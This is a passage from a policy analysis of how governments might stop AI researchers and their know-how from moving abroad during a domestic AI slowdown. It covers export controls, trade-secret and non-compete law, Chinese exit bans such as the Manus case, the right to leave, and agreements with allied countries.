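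Similar rules apply abroad. An American in London who explains controlled technology to a British colleague exports it to Britain. If she explains it to a Chinese colleague in the same office, BIS treats that as a deemed reexport, which may need a separate licence.

Published information is exempt from export controls, and so is fundamental research, meaning research whose results researchers ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret. Most university work on AI qualifies, but a company's unpublished training methods do not.

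The 2014 edition of the regulations (govinfo, 2014) also counted it as a release of technology when someone applied abroad the personal knowledge or experience she had acquired in the United States. The definition that replaced this one in 2016, *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, covers only inspection by a foreigner and oral or written exchanges with one. An emigrant who uses what she learned therefore no longer seems to release technology until she explains it or shows someone her code.

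### The rule on "US persons"

A separate rule restricts what Americans do, whatever information they use. eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* requires citizens and green card holders anywhere in the world to get a licence before supporting foreign work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, certain countries' missiles, or military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Support includes any employment that they know may help such work, so American law can already forbid them to take certain jobs.

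In October 2022, BIS used this rule against China's advanced chip plants, on the grounds that their chips could help build weapons of mass destruction. Within days, the Dutch company ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers, and the American toolmakers Lam Research and KLA withdrew engineers from YMTC, a large Chinese memory-chip maker. *The Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. One of them, Gerald Yin, stayed at AMEC, the equipment maker he founded. Its annual report for 2024 listed him as a Chinese citizen.

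The rule is now narrower than those first withdrawals suggest. According to the eCFR, the chip provisions cover authorising, delivering or servicing equipment, but not clerical work. They also exempt Americans working for companies based in the United States or certain friendly countries, unless Chinese owners control the company.

The withdrawals are good evidence that a rule restricting individuals can work quickly when their employers want to obey it. ASML and Lam Research had a lot to lose in the United States, so they enforced the rule on their own staff. An American who worked directly for a Chinese AI company would not have an employer with the same reason to withdraw her.

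In May 2025, BIS (2025) warned that the rule on US persons could also apply to AI. An American may need a licence for work that she knows may help train models for companies based in China, if she also knows that the models will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Under these regulations, being aware that something is highly probable also counts as knowing it. An American at a Chinese laboratory would therefore run a greater legal risk if newspapers had reported the laboratory's military contracts. BIS also threatened to put foreign companies that train such models on its trade blacklist, even if they had broken no American rule.

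BIS has proposed extending the controls to cover help given to ordinary foreign armed forces, but the regulations in force in August 2026 did not include the change. The proposal relied on authority from Congress over Americans' activities "relating to specific foreign military, security, or intelligence services", a category that does not include a commercial AI company in London.

### Secret patents and nuclear secrets

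The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US patent office forbid an inventor to disclose an invention if a defence agency thinks publication would harm national security. An inventor who disobeys can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. About 6,000 secrecy orders were in force in 2022, according to the Federation of American Scientists. These orders normally follow a patent application, so a company can avoid them by keeping a training method as a trade secret instead of trying to patent it.

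Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works privately, has never seen a classified document and hasn't applied for a patent. This is called the "born secret" doctrine. In 1979, the government used it to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article by Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. Six months later, a Wisconsin newspaper published similar material. The government then dropped the case, and no appeals court ruled on the doctrine.

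A born-secret law would be much harder to apply to AI than to nuclear weapons. Early nuclear weapons research took place mostly in government laboratories, whereas researchers have been publishing the main ideas behind language models for years. Such a law could cover only new methods, and thousands of people would have to judge which of their own ideas were secret.

The nuclear rule closest to what a slowdown would need is the Energy Department's Part 810, which restricts work rather than information. It requires Americans to get permission before helping many foreign nuclear programmes. Allen Ho, an engineer and naturalised American citizen, recruited experts in the United States to help a Chinese state-owned reactor company without that permission. He pleaded guilty in 2017 and was sentenced to two years in prison.

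### What applies to AI today

The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights only of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to King & Spalding. That is ten times the threshold in the superintelligence bill. Companies based in the United States and some allied countries could use an exception to send their weights to most of the world, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The rule would therefore probably have let OpenAI send its weights to its London office, provided the office was secure enough.

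The entry for model weights stayed on BIS's list, unenforced, until the November 2026 regulation on remote access to chips removed it, according to Morrison Foerster. That entry never covered training methods. An American can now probably explain an unpublished training method to a British colleague without a licence, unless the information would also help to make something still on the list.

Some information that AI companies handle may already be on that list. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that testing whether a model can help make biological weapons could release controlled information to the tester. A foreign safety researcher might therefore need a licence for work that a slowdown is meant to encourage.

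The government can also restrict one company without changing the list, as it did with its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. That was the first time the Commerce Department had treated access to an AI model as an export, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The letter relied partly on the rules about military intelligence in China and similar countries, but it applied to foreigners of every nationality. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. A second letter, two weeks after the first, exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the limits on Mythos 5 but left the limits on Fable 5 in place.

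Officials may well use such letters again. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, considers export controls an appropriate way to deal with uncooperative AI companies. He cited earlier limits on encryption and on foreigners' use of technology. Employees cut off from their company's models by such a letter would still know what they had learned before it arrived.

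### Speech, memory and publishing first

The First Amendment makes it hard for the US government to control ideas. In 1995, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued because officials had told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a panel of appeals judges ruled in 1999 that source code is speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that source code is speech. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the government may regulate what code does even though code is also speech.

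A paper explaining a training method would probably get strong protection under these rulings. Model weights would get less, since people rarely read them to learn the author's ideas. Paid work for a foreign organisation may get even less. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to listed terrorist groups, even about settling disputes peacefully. A British AI company is a different kind of organisation, but a slowdown law would still be easier to defend if it banned Americans from working on certain projects than if it banned them from discussing those projects.

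Theft of trade secrets is also hard to prove when the know-how is carried only in memory. Prosecutors usually win these cases by showing that the defendant took files. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had uploaded more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. If he had taken only what he remembered, prosecutors would have had to show that a Chinese company's design came from his memory and not from its own engineers. AI companies often discover similar methods independently, and one can rarely tell from a model's behaviour who thought of the method used to train it.

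Someone can also escape an export control on a method by publishing it first. Once the method is freely available online, the regulations no longer cover it, and she can discuss it with anyone. Publishing would probably breach her contract, and her former employer could sue. To prevent publication, the government would have to review papers beforehand, the kind of control the courts ruled against in *Bernstein*.

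### Taiwan's and South Korea's laws for chip engineers

Taiwan and South Korea worry about Chinese companies hiring their chip engineers. Their laws set long prison sentences for passing on secrets and impose some controls on travel and jobs.

| | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies | A list of "national core key technologies", which had 22 entries in December 2023, including chip-making at 14 nanometres or below | More than 70 "national core technologies", and a separate list of "strategic" ones that includes advanced memory chips |
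| Travel | People on projects with enough government funding need approval to visit China, for up to three years after leaving the work | A company that suspects a leak can ask the government for designated experts' travel records |
| Foreign jobs | Chinese companies may not recruit without permission | Companies can sign contracts with designated experts that limit foreign jobs |
| Prison for passing on secrets | 5 to 12 years if done for China or another foreign power; 3 to 10 years for use abroad | At least 3 years for core technologies; at least 5 for strategic ones |

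These laws protect trade secrets but don't stop engineers from using their general skills. Taiwan's travel rule also doesn't require approval for engineers on projects that their companies fund themselves.

Taiwanese investigators opened more than 100 cases of suspected illegal recruitment by Chinese companies between late 2020 and early 2025. The first prosecution over core key technologies, in August 2025, involved a Japanese company. Prosecutors charged three former employees of TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, with taking secrets about its newest process to help the equipment maker Tokyo Electron. One had moved to Tokyo Electron and allegedly got former colleagues to let him photograph confidential material. Prosecutors sought up to 14 years in prison.

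South Korean police recorded 27 leaks of technology to other countries in 2024, 20 of them to China. Courts have punished such leaks much less severely than the law permits. According to the Federation of Korean Industries, a business group, 61% of the 33 first-instance verdicts under the main technology law in 2021 were acquittals, and another 27% were suspended sentences. Parliament has since raised the fines and made intent easier to prove. A case from December 2025 comes close to the problem of knowledge that employees carry in their heads. Prosecutors alleged that a former Samsung researcher had copied hundreds of steps of a memory-chip process into a notebook by hand before joining CXMT, a Chinese competitor.

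It is hard to tell whether the laws have kept engineers at home. The number of Taiwanese working in China fell from about 395,000 in 2019 to 163,000 in 2021, according to Taiwan's statistics office, but the pandemic explains much of the drop. Taiwan did not tighten its laws until 2022, and the number rose slightly that year. CXMT became one of the world's largest makers of memory chips despite the Korean prosecutions. It might have grown faster without them, but nobody seems to have estimated by how much.

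### Trade secrets and non-compete clauses

Employers have their own reasons to stop know-how from leaving, with or without a slowdown. Under US federal law, stealing a trade secret can bring up to ten years in prison, or 15 if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. A company can also sue. Trade secrets can include information an employee remembers as well as files they copy, but not the employee's general skill, and much engineering judgement falls somewhere between the two. Federal law also prevents a judge from blocking someone's new job merely because of what they know.

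To enforce a non-compete clause, an employer only has to prove where the person now works. California does not enforce these clauses against employees, and a law in force since 2024 extends this to contracts signed elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore cannot use them to stop their San Francisco staff from joining a competitor. Britain does enforce non-compete clauses if they are reasonable. *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some British staff on full pay for up to a year after they resigned, so that they could not start at another company.

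Paid waiting periods work partly because know-how becomes outdated. The compute needed for a given performance has halved every eight months. If the value of a researcher's know-how falls at the same rate, 35% of it is left after a year (0.5^1.5). During a pause, the frontier at home would stop advancing, so her know-how would keep more of its value while she waited. A government could pay for longer waiting periods. Keeping 500 researchers away from competitors for a year at $1 million each would cost $500 million.

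Non-competes can also push people out. Michigan accidentally began to allow their enforcement in 1985. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that inventors there changed employers about 8% less often afterwards than inventors in comparable states. *Regional Disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) found that more inventors left Michigan for states that did not enforce non-competes. An engineer who expected California to introduce such clauses for AI might leave before she had to sign one.

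Contracts are harder to enforce across borders. English courts will generally enforce a foreign order to pay money but not one barring someone from a job, so an American company would have to sue again in London. Even winning in court may have limited effect. Liang Mong-song, one of TSMC's leading engineers, left in 2009 and joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC fought a long legal dispute with him, but he had been at Samsung for four years by the time Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working there, and the 2015 ruling applied only until the end of that year. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and helped it make much more advanced chips.

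Companies that sell in the United States are easier to punish than people. Motorola sued Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, after it hired Motorola engineers in Malaysia who took thousands of documents with them. In 2024, a US appeals court allowed damages under federal trade-secret law for Hytera's sales around the world, because some of the misuse had taken place in the United States. A relocated team that wanted American customers would have to take such a lawsuit seriously, but a team working for a Chinese company that sold only in China could largely ignore it.

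### An American who joins a foreign laboratory

Suppose a US citizen trains models at a company in San Francisco, and Congress pauses all training runs above 10²⁵ operations. She takes a job at a locally owned laboratory in London, where such runs are still legal. She brings no files, and her contract contains only a standard confidentiality clause. The table compares her position with that of an American colleague who goes to Beijing.

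| | London | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on technology | No licence for general training methods | Usually none, unless the methods serve weapons or military intelligence |
| US-persons rule | Does not apply | Applies if she knows her work may help train models for those uses |
| Secrecy order | Only if the patent office has issued one for her invention | The same |
| Non-compete clause | Void in California | Void in California |
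| Trade-secret law | Forbids passing on specific secrets, which is hard to prove | The same, with longer sentences if she means to benefit the state |
| The pause itself | Applies only if Congress extends it to Americans abroad | The same |

No existing rule therefore stops the woman in London from openly training a model, though doing so would be a crime in San Francisco. Her old employer might still warn her not to reveal particular methods.

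Congress could close this gap by requiring US persons to get a licence before working abroad on any training run that would be illegal at home. It can regulate citizens' conduct abroad, and Part 810 is a precedent for licensing technical help. The rule could exempt work in countries with equivalent limits. It could also exempt safety research and publication, which would reduce the conflict with free speech. Violations would also be easier to prove, because prosecutors would need evidence of what a researcher worked on, not of where each idea came from.

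Such a law would not cover many of the people most likely to leave. A Chinese or British citizen who returned home would no longer be a US person unless she kept a green card, and she could give that up. American citizens could escape the law only by renouncing their citizenship, which in practice requires having another. If, for example, 100 researchers wanted to leave, 40 of them were US persons, and the law deterred three quarters of those 40, the other 70 researchers would still go.

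The government would also struggle to arrest those who broke the law and stayed abroad. Countries normally extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both places, and a frontier training run would be legal in Britain. The threat of prosecution would mainly affect people who wanted to come home, visit their parents or work for an American company again, which is probably most Americans in London.

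## Restrictions on leaving the country

A government that cannot control what its researchers do abroad may try to stop them from leaving. An exit restriction is a state measure that stops a person from leaving the country or requires permission to leave, and an exit ban is one aimed at a named person. China uses both on people who work in AI. A country in a slowdown would also be trying to keep know-how at home, though its goal would be to prevent progress elsewhere, while China's is to speed up its own AI development.

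### China's travel controls

Only some of these controls appear in published law. The rest are known from journalists whose sources would not give their names.

| Measure | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States | Reported 2025 | Unnamed sources |
| DeepSeek's parent company holds some employees' passports | Reported 2025 | Unnamed sources |
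| Selected AI staff at private companies need approval to travel abroad | Reported May 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| Investors may not transfer restricted technology by sending staff abroad without permission | In force 1 July 2026 | Order 837, Article 13 |
| Officials may bar citizens who break technology-export rules from leaving | In force 15 September 2026 | Order 841, Article 4 |
| Some AI and chip executives' spouses and children also need approval | Reported September 2026 | Unnamed sources |

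The *Wall Street Journal* reported the 2025 advice, which was not a ban. *The Information* reported that DeepSeek employees had surrendered their passports. An employee whose company has locked up her passport can hardly travel, but border officers have no order to stop her. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers who analysed the new rules, similarly note that for public officials, an employer's internal approval process has a different legal basis from a ban enforced at the border.

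The approval requirement is stricter. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, says it applies to some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* made this sound like a rule for everyone who works in AI, which goes beyond what Bloomberg reported. Nobody outside the government seems to know how many people need approval.

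In September, Bloomberg reported that close relatives of some executives also needed approval, even for short trips abroad (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). This could deter someone from staying abroad after a conference, because her family would still be in China. The reports are plausible, since China has long restricted nuclear scientists and state executives in this way, but the government has not confirmed them.

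Order 837 regulates investment abroad. Its Article 13, translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations*, bars investors from transferring prohibited technology by sending technical staff across borders, organising people to work abroad, giving technical guidance remotely, or arranging training. Investors need permission to transfer restricted technology in these ways. CMS's *China issues new regulation governing outbound investment activities* notes that "investors" include individuals, so the article would cover a founder who opened a subsidiary in Singapore and sent her engineers there. It does not seem to cover an engineer who took a job with a foreign company, since she would not be investing.

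Investors who break the order's approval rules can be fined between 0.1% and 1% of the investment, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The maximum fine on a $2 billion deal would be only $20 million. The government can also force them to sell the investment, which is a much stronger deterrent.

Order 841 covers the engineer whom Order 837 does not, because it applies to any Chinese citizen. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets central government departments bar a citizen from leaving if she has broken rules on exporting technology and this may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan point out that her occupation or employer is not enough to justify a ban. The approval list therefore needs some other legal basis, perhaps the 2013 exit law, which already allowed bans on people who might harm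 national security.

Bans under Order 841 for technology violations have no fixed length, while those for the other offences in Article 4 last six months to three years. Officials must give written reasons and explain how to appeal, unless doing so might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Georgetown law professor Mark Jia warned that officials define national security so broadly that people could easily lose even these protections, according to *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026), a news-agency report published by ETV Bharat. The immigration authority says ordinary travel is unaffected, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026).

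The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* found no implementing rules for Order 841. A column by the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) found no reported use of the order as of 6 November.

Both orders depend on which technologies count as restricted, and on 16 October the commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list. These include core technology for models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Open-source technology would be exempt, and Chinese companies release many of their models openly. Companies already have to register exports of the proposed technologies, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese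 AI* (2026). If the ministry adopts the list, knowledge of more AI technologies could be grounds for keeping a Chinese engineer in the country.

### The Manus case

The best-documented use of an exit ban in AI involves the start-up Manus. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It launched Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports, in March 2025. That summer, it moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore and laid off employees in China. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* says the company moved to get round American limits on investment in Chinese AI.

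Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for about $2 billion. Chinese regulators then investigated whether the sale had broken export controls. In March 2026, they reportedly barred the chief executive from leaving China, according to *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a note by CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls. *The Straits Times* cites a *Financial Times* report that the ban covered two of the three founders. In April, the regulators ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

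Meta had cut Manus off from its internal data by early June, and the founders were discussing raising about $1 billion towards buying the company back, according to The Straits Times' *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*. In August, Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data created since the sale. Manus also promised to build products for the Chinese market, according to Hindustan Times. The same article calls the founders' exit ban temporary, which suggests the ban has ended, but gives no date.

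By March 2026, the company's registration, headquarters, key staff and owner were all outside China, but founders were inside the country. Their presence probably gave the government much of its leverage, although Meta also earns billions from Chinese advertisers and had its own reasons to cooperate. An exit ban could not have held the founders if they had stayed in Singapore. A country that slowed AI development could likewise use exit bans against emigrants who came home to visit, and some would then stop visiting.

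The government had no published rule like Order 841 when it barred the founders. CISTEC considers Article 4 a clear legal basis for such bans, so the law seems to formalize what the government was already doing.

### Soviet and American precedents

The Soviet Union required its citizens to get an exit visa before leaving, and for most of its history it let almost nobody emigrate. From about 1970, it let more people go, mainly Jews, ethnic Germans and Armenians. Applicants usually needed a reference from their employer, so they had to reveal their plans at work, and many lost their jobs.

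Soviet officials refused exit visas to many scientists and engineers because they had supposedly learned state secrets at work. Alexander Lerner, a prominent researcher in cybernetics, applied to leave in 1971 and was not allowed to go until 1988. His knowledge was surely out of date long before then. In 1972, the government also began to tax emigrants who had degrees. It charged them up to about 12,000 roubles, several years' salary, supposedly to repay the state for their education. It stopped collecting the tax the next year under American pressure.

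Under these controls, few people got out without permission. About 51,000 Jews emigrated in 1979, when relations with the United States were fairly good, and fewer than 1,000 in 1984, when they were bad. But the Soviet Union policed its entire population to enforce the controls, and it lost the skills of Lerner and many other refused applicants, who could no longer work in their fields. The Soviet government wanted their research. Losing such skills would matter less to a government that had banned the research anyway.

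US immigration officials also barred Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket engineer at the California Institute of Technology, from leaving the country after he lost his security clearance in 1950 and tried to go home. He spent five years under restrictions in California before the government let him go in 1955, during negotiations over Americans held in China. He then led China's missile programme. The delay may have slowed the programme but did not prevent it, and holding him probably made him less willing to work with Americans again.

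### The right to leave

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A government may restrict this right only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, explained these conditions in its General Comment 27 of 1999. A restriction must be proportionate and the least intrusive way of achieving its purpose. The committee says a state fails this test if it stops someone from leaving merely because she holds state secrets. A government would therefore need evidence about what a particular AI researcher was likely to do, beyond the fact that she knew how to train a frontier model.

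The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006). Bartik had worked for a state aerospace company, where he had access to secrets. After he resigned, he asked for a passport to visit his sick father in Germany. Officials refused and barred him from travelling abroad until 2001. The court ruled that this violated his right to leave, because Russia had not explained how keeping him at home protected its secrets when he could have passed them on without going abroad or meeting anyone. This argument is even stronger for AI, because an engineer can explain a training method over a video call.

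China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so Article 12 does not bind it. Human rights groups still criticize its exit restrictions. Human Rights Watch (2025) found that officials in some places made passports harder to get, apparently because other residents had emigrated illegally. In June 2026, China pledged to correct unlawful limits on the movement of people whose relatives were involved in crimes, according to Amnesty International's *EU action needed to end China's exit bans targeting human rights defenders*. The pledge would not help the family of an AI executive who has committed no crime.

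### What an American restriction would have to satisfy

The United States has ratified the covenant, but Americans generally cannot enforce it in their own courts. The main limits come from three Supreme Court cases about passports, which US citizens normally need to travel abroad.

In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the US Supreme Court said that the freedom to travel is part of the liberty protected by the Fifth Amendment. It ruled that the secretary of state could not refuse people passports over their communist beliefs without authority from Congress. In *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), Congress had passed a law providing that authority, but the court struck it down because it denied passports to all members of registered communist organisations, regardless of what they knew or did, or where and why they were travelling.

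*Haig v. Agee* (1981) gave the government more power to restrict travel. Philip Agee, a former CIA officer living abroad, had announced a campaign to expose the agency's staff. The court let the government revoke his passport because his conduct was likely to seriously damage national security or foreign policy.

A travel ban on everyone who had worked at OpenAI or Anthropic would look much like the law in *Aptheker*. A rule that let officials refuse a passport to an engineer who had agreed to train an illegal model in Beijing would be closer to *Agee*. Agee had declared his plans in public, though, and most engineers would know not to do that. The law should also give people the reasons for a refusal and a quick hearing. It would be easier to defend if it covered only certain destinations, because the Supreme Court upheld limits on travel to Cuba in *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965).

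Congress might have more freedom than these cases suggest. It already denies passports to people with large unpaid tax debts. In 2021, a federal appeals court upheld that rule and asked only whether the government had a rational reason for it. If the Supreme Court applied the same test, a targeted AI restriction would probably survive.

A law about passports would miss many of the likely emigrants, since foreigners can leave on their own countries' passports. Immigration rules let officers stop a foreigner whose departure would harm the country, including someone likely to disclose defence information, but it is doubtful whether a commercial training method counts as defence information. Holding a British citizen against her will would also cause a diplomatic dispute with Britain, whose cooperation the slowdown might need. The United States does not routinely check passports when people leave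 by land, so even an American without one might be able to drive to Canada.

### Restrictions in Europe

Most European countries have accepted the provision that Russia violated in *Bartik*. They would have to show that a restriction had a legal basis and was necessary in the particular person's case, and they would probably have to review it regularly. Britain has not ratified that provision, but it is bound by the UN covenant.

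European Union law adds a stricter test for EU citizens who want to move to another member state. A government can stop them on security grounds only if their own conduct poses a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat. It cannot stop one person from leaving to discourage others. A French engineer could therefore take a train to Brussels and fly to Singapore from there, unless Belgium also had evidence against her and agreed to stop her.

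The UN covenant also lets governments suspend the right to leave during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. A government that believed AI might kill everyone could try to use this exception. It would have to explain why it needed to close the border when it might be enough to ban dangerous training runs at home and ask other countries to do the same.

### Whether governments may hold skilled people

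The philosophers Gillian Brock and Michael Blake debated a related question in their 2015 book *Debating Brain Drain*. They focused mostly on doctors and nurses who leave poor countries that badly need them.

Brock argues that a poor country with a legitimate government may sometimes require skilled people to work there for a year or two before they emigrate, or to pay a tax if they leave, because the country has paid for their training and their departure harms people who depend on them. Her conditions are that students know about the requirement before they begin training, that it does not burden them too heavily, and that the government is making a sincere effort to meet its citizens' needs.

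Blake replies that a liberal state has no right to force people to stay just because their skills are useful. Its authority over a person rests on the life she shares with others under its laws, and she may end that relationship by leaving. On this view, even a policy that saved lives could wrong the nurse by treating her as a national resource. Rich countries could help in other ways, for example by training more of their own staff.

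Neither argument fits a slowdown well. An engineer who moved from San Francisco to London would not deprive people at home of a service they need, because her frontier work would be illegal there anyway. Brock's argument about repaying education is also weak here, because many of the researchers did their first degrees in other countries. The case for preventing researchers from leaving would rest on the harm their work abroad might do to everyone, including people at home.

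Blake's objection is somewhat weaker here, because preventing harm to others is a more ordinary reason for coercion than keeping a useful worker. But preventing harm would justify stopping only the people who were going to do harm. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 frontier researchers in the earlier example would emigrate to continue banned work. A ban on all of them would confine 1,900 innocent people. If officials instead judged each case, and stopped 80% of the 100 and, by mistake, 10% of the others, they would stop 270 people, of whom 190, or about 70%, would be innocent.

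The case for coercion is stronger if the danger is extreme, and weaker if the destination country already regulates AI well. Travel limits are also easier to justify when people consent to them. A government could ask new recruits to accept limits in exchange for access to the most sensitive methods, as some intelligence staff do. Imposing them on people who chose their careers when AI research was open would be harder to justify, because it would violate Brock's condition of advance notice.

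### Whether exit restrictions keep people in

Nobody has published a count of how many Chinese AI researchers wanted to leave and could not, so there is no good estimate of how well China's controls work. The available evidence is a handful of named cases, anonymous reports and journalists' impressions. Most of the controls are less than a year old.

Hindustan Times reports that Chinese founders still move to Singapore, but more discreetly. Some companies now have both Chinese and foreign founders. Other founders arrive with little more than an idea, giving up Chinese subsidies to start abroad. If this is common, the controls may be better at keeping established companies in China than at keeping people who have not yet built anything. A founder who leaves that early takes less know-how with her, though she may develop much more abroad.

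People may also leave early because they expect a restriction. The Straits Times and Tom's Hardware both suggest that ambitious Chinese engineers will go abroad before they become important enough to be listed. Neither gives data, but East Germany is a historical example. About 199,000 people left for the West in 1960, or some 17,000 a month. About 30,000 left in July 1961, amid fears that the border would close, and the government began building the Berlin Wall on 13 August. Other pressures, such as the forced collectivisation of farms, also drove people out, so fear of closure does not explain the whole increase.

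The number of researchers that a restriction keeps in the country, after allowing for these reactions, is roughly

net number kept = s × (D − E) − F − R

D is the number of researchers who would leave during the slowdown without a restriction, and E is the number of them who leave before it takes effect. The restriction stops a share s of the rest. F is the number of others who would have stayed without a restriction but leave early for fear of being trapped, and R is the number of foreign researchers who decide not to come.

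Suppose 100 researchers would leave if there were no restrictions. If 50 of them go while Congress debates the law, and the law stops 80% of the rest, it keeps 40 people in the country. If another 20 leave out of fear and 25 foreigners stay away, the country ends up with five fewer researchers than if it had done nothing. If the government surprised everyone, so that nobody left during the debate or out of fear, the law would stop 80 people. Even with 25 foreigners staying away, the country would have 55 more researchers than if it had done nothing. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why governments that restrict exit prefer to act without warning. A democracy would struggle to do that, because it would have to pass a law first.

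China's controls may also discourage its citizens from coming home. A Chinese researcher in California might hesitate to join DeepSeek if she might then need permission to visit friends in America. Recruiters say more researchers are returning to China, but their reports cover a period that began before the 2026 controls, so they are weak evidence of the controls' effect.

China's exit restrictions could reduce the number of researchers who move there during an American slowdown. Someone who went to China expecting a one-year pause might not be allowed to leave when it ended, so the move would have to be worth making even if it were permanent. Chinese citizens who had to leave the United States because they lost their visas would have less choice, and China's restrictions could then prevent them from returning.

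A researcher who stays at home can still help a foreign company remotely. In China, Article 13 covers technical guidance given across borders, at least by investors. An American government could also make such advice illegal, but it would have to detect it among ordinary emails and video calls. If it could do that, it would have less need for an exit ban, whose main advantage is that officials can enforce it without knowing what anyone says.

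## Agreements with destination countries and conditions on chip sales

A researcher who is free to leave still needs a country where her work is legal and chips are available. A country that restricts AI development could therefore let researchers leave but try to limit where they can continue their work. It could persuade other countries to slow down too, supply chips only to countries that don't host the halted work, or refuse to buy models trained abroad in breach of its rules.

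### A slowdown shared with allies

Amodei hopes that the leading companies, with help from the US and other democratic governments, could agree on "common safety standards as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. Agreements with a fairly small number of governments, including those of Britain, Canada, Switzerland and France, could cover many of the places researchers want to go. Britain's agreement would matter most because it already has frontier research.

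An ally could ban the same training runs as the restricting country, or it could let its own companies carry on and turn away only projects that came from that country. The narrower promise would be hard to keep. If a London laboratory hired ten engineers from San Francisco for an existing project, nobody could say whether that counted as moving a project. Banning the training runs avoids this problem because the ban applies wherever a project came from.

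Allies could watch for very large training runs in each other's data centres, and engineers who change jobs rarely keep it secret. A government that adopted the limit and then granted generous exemptions would be harder to detect. Allies also seldom punish each other severely, so the most likely penalty for breaking the agreement is that the others would abandon the slowdown too.

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue in Mint that the prospect of later losses can be enough to keep a country to an agreement, because governments deal with each other repeatedly and those losses may exceed the immediate gain from cheating. Whether they do depends on how much time the agreement has left. For example, a country might gain 5 points by cheating but lose 2 points for every year the agreement would otherwise have lasted. With four years left, it would lose 8 points, so it keeps its promise. With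 two years left, it would lose only 4, so it cheats. An agreement with a fixed end date therefore gets weaker as the date approaches, although short pauses with fixed end dates would drive out the fewest researchers.

Each country that joins also gives the rest more reason to stay out. If Britain and France joined, Canada or the United Arab Emirates could expect to attract the researchers who would have moved to those two countries.

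### Chips in exchange for not hosting

The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips is a precedent for conditional sales. Its licence requirement is aimed at Chinese companies, but a slowdown law could apply the same requirement to anyone training a model that would be illegal in the United States. Congress could impose this requirement on American chips without any other country's consent. Licences for cloud companies could carry the same condition, which would matter because five American companies own most of the world's AI compute.

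Suppliers would do much of the checking on how chips are used. Under the November rule, if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know that the data centre will put the chips to a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers customers who train models on behalf of Chinese companies. A slowdown law would need a similar provision, because otherwise a relocated team could hire a local contractor to train its models.

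A data centre that broke the condition would lose its supply of new chips. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or trade blacklisting. But the chips already installed would keep working, and a team with 35,000 H100s could pass the superintelligence bill's threshold in about eight days, long before a shortage of new chips affected it. For a short pause, the threat of these penalties therefore has to deter the host in advance, because imposing them afterwards would achieve little.

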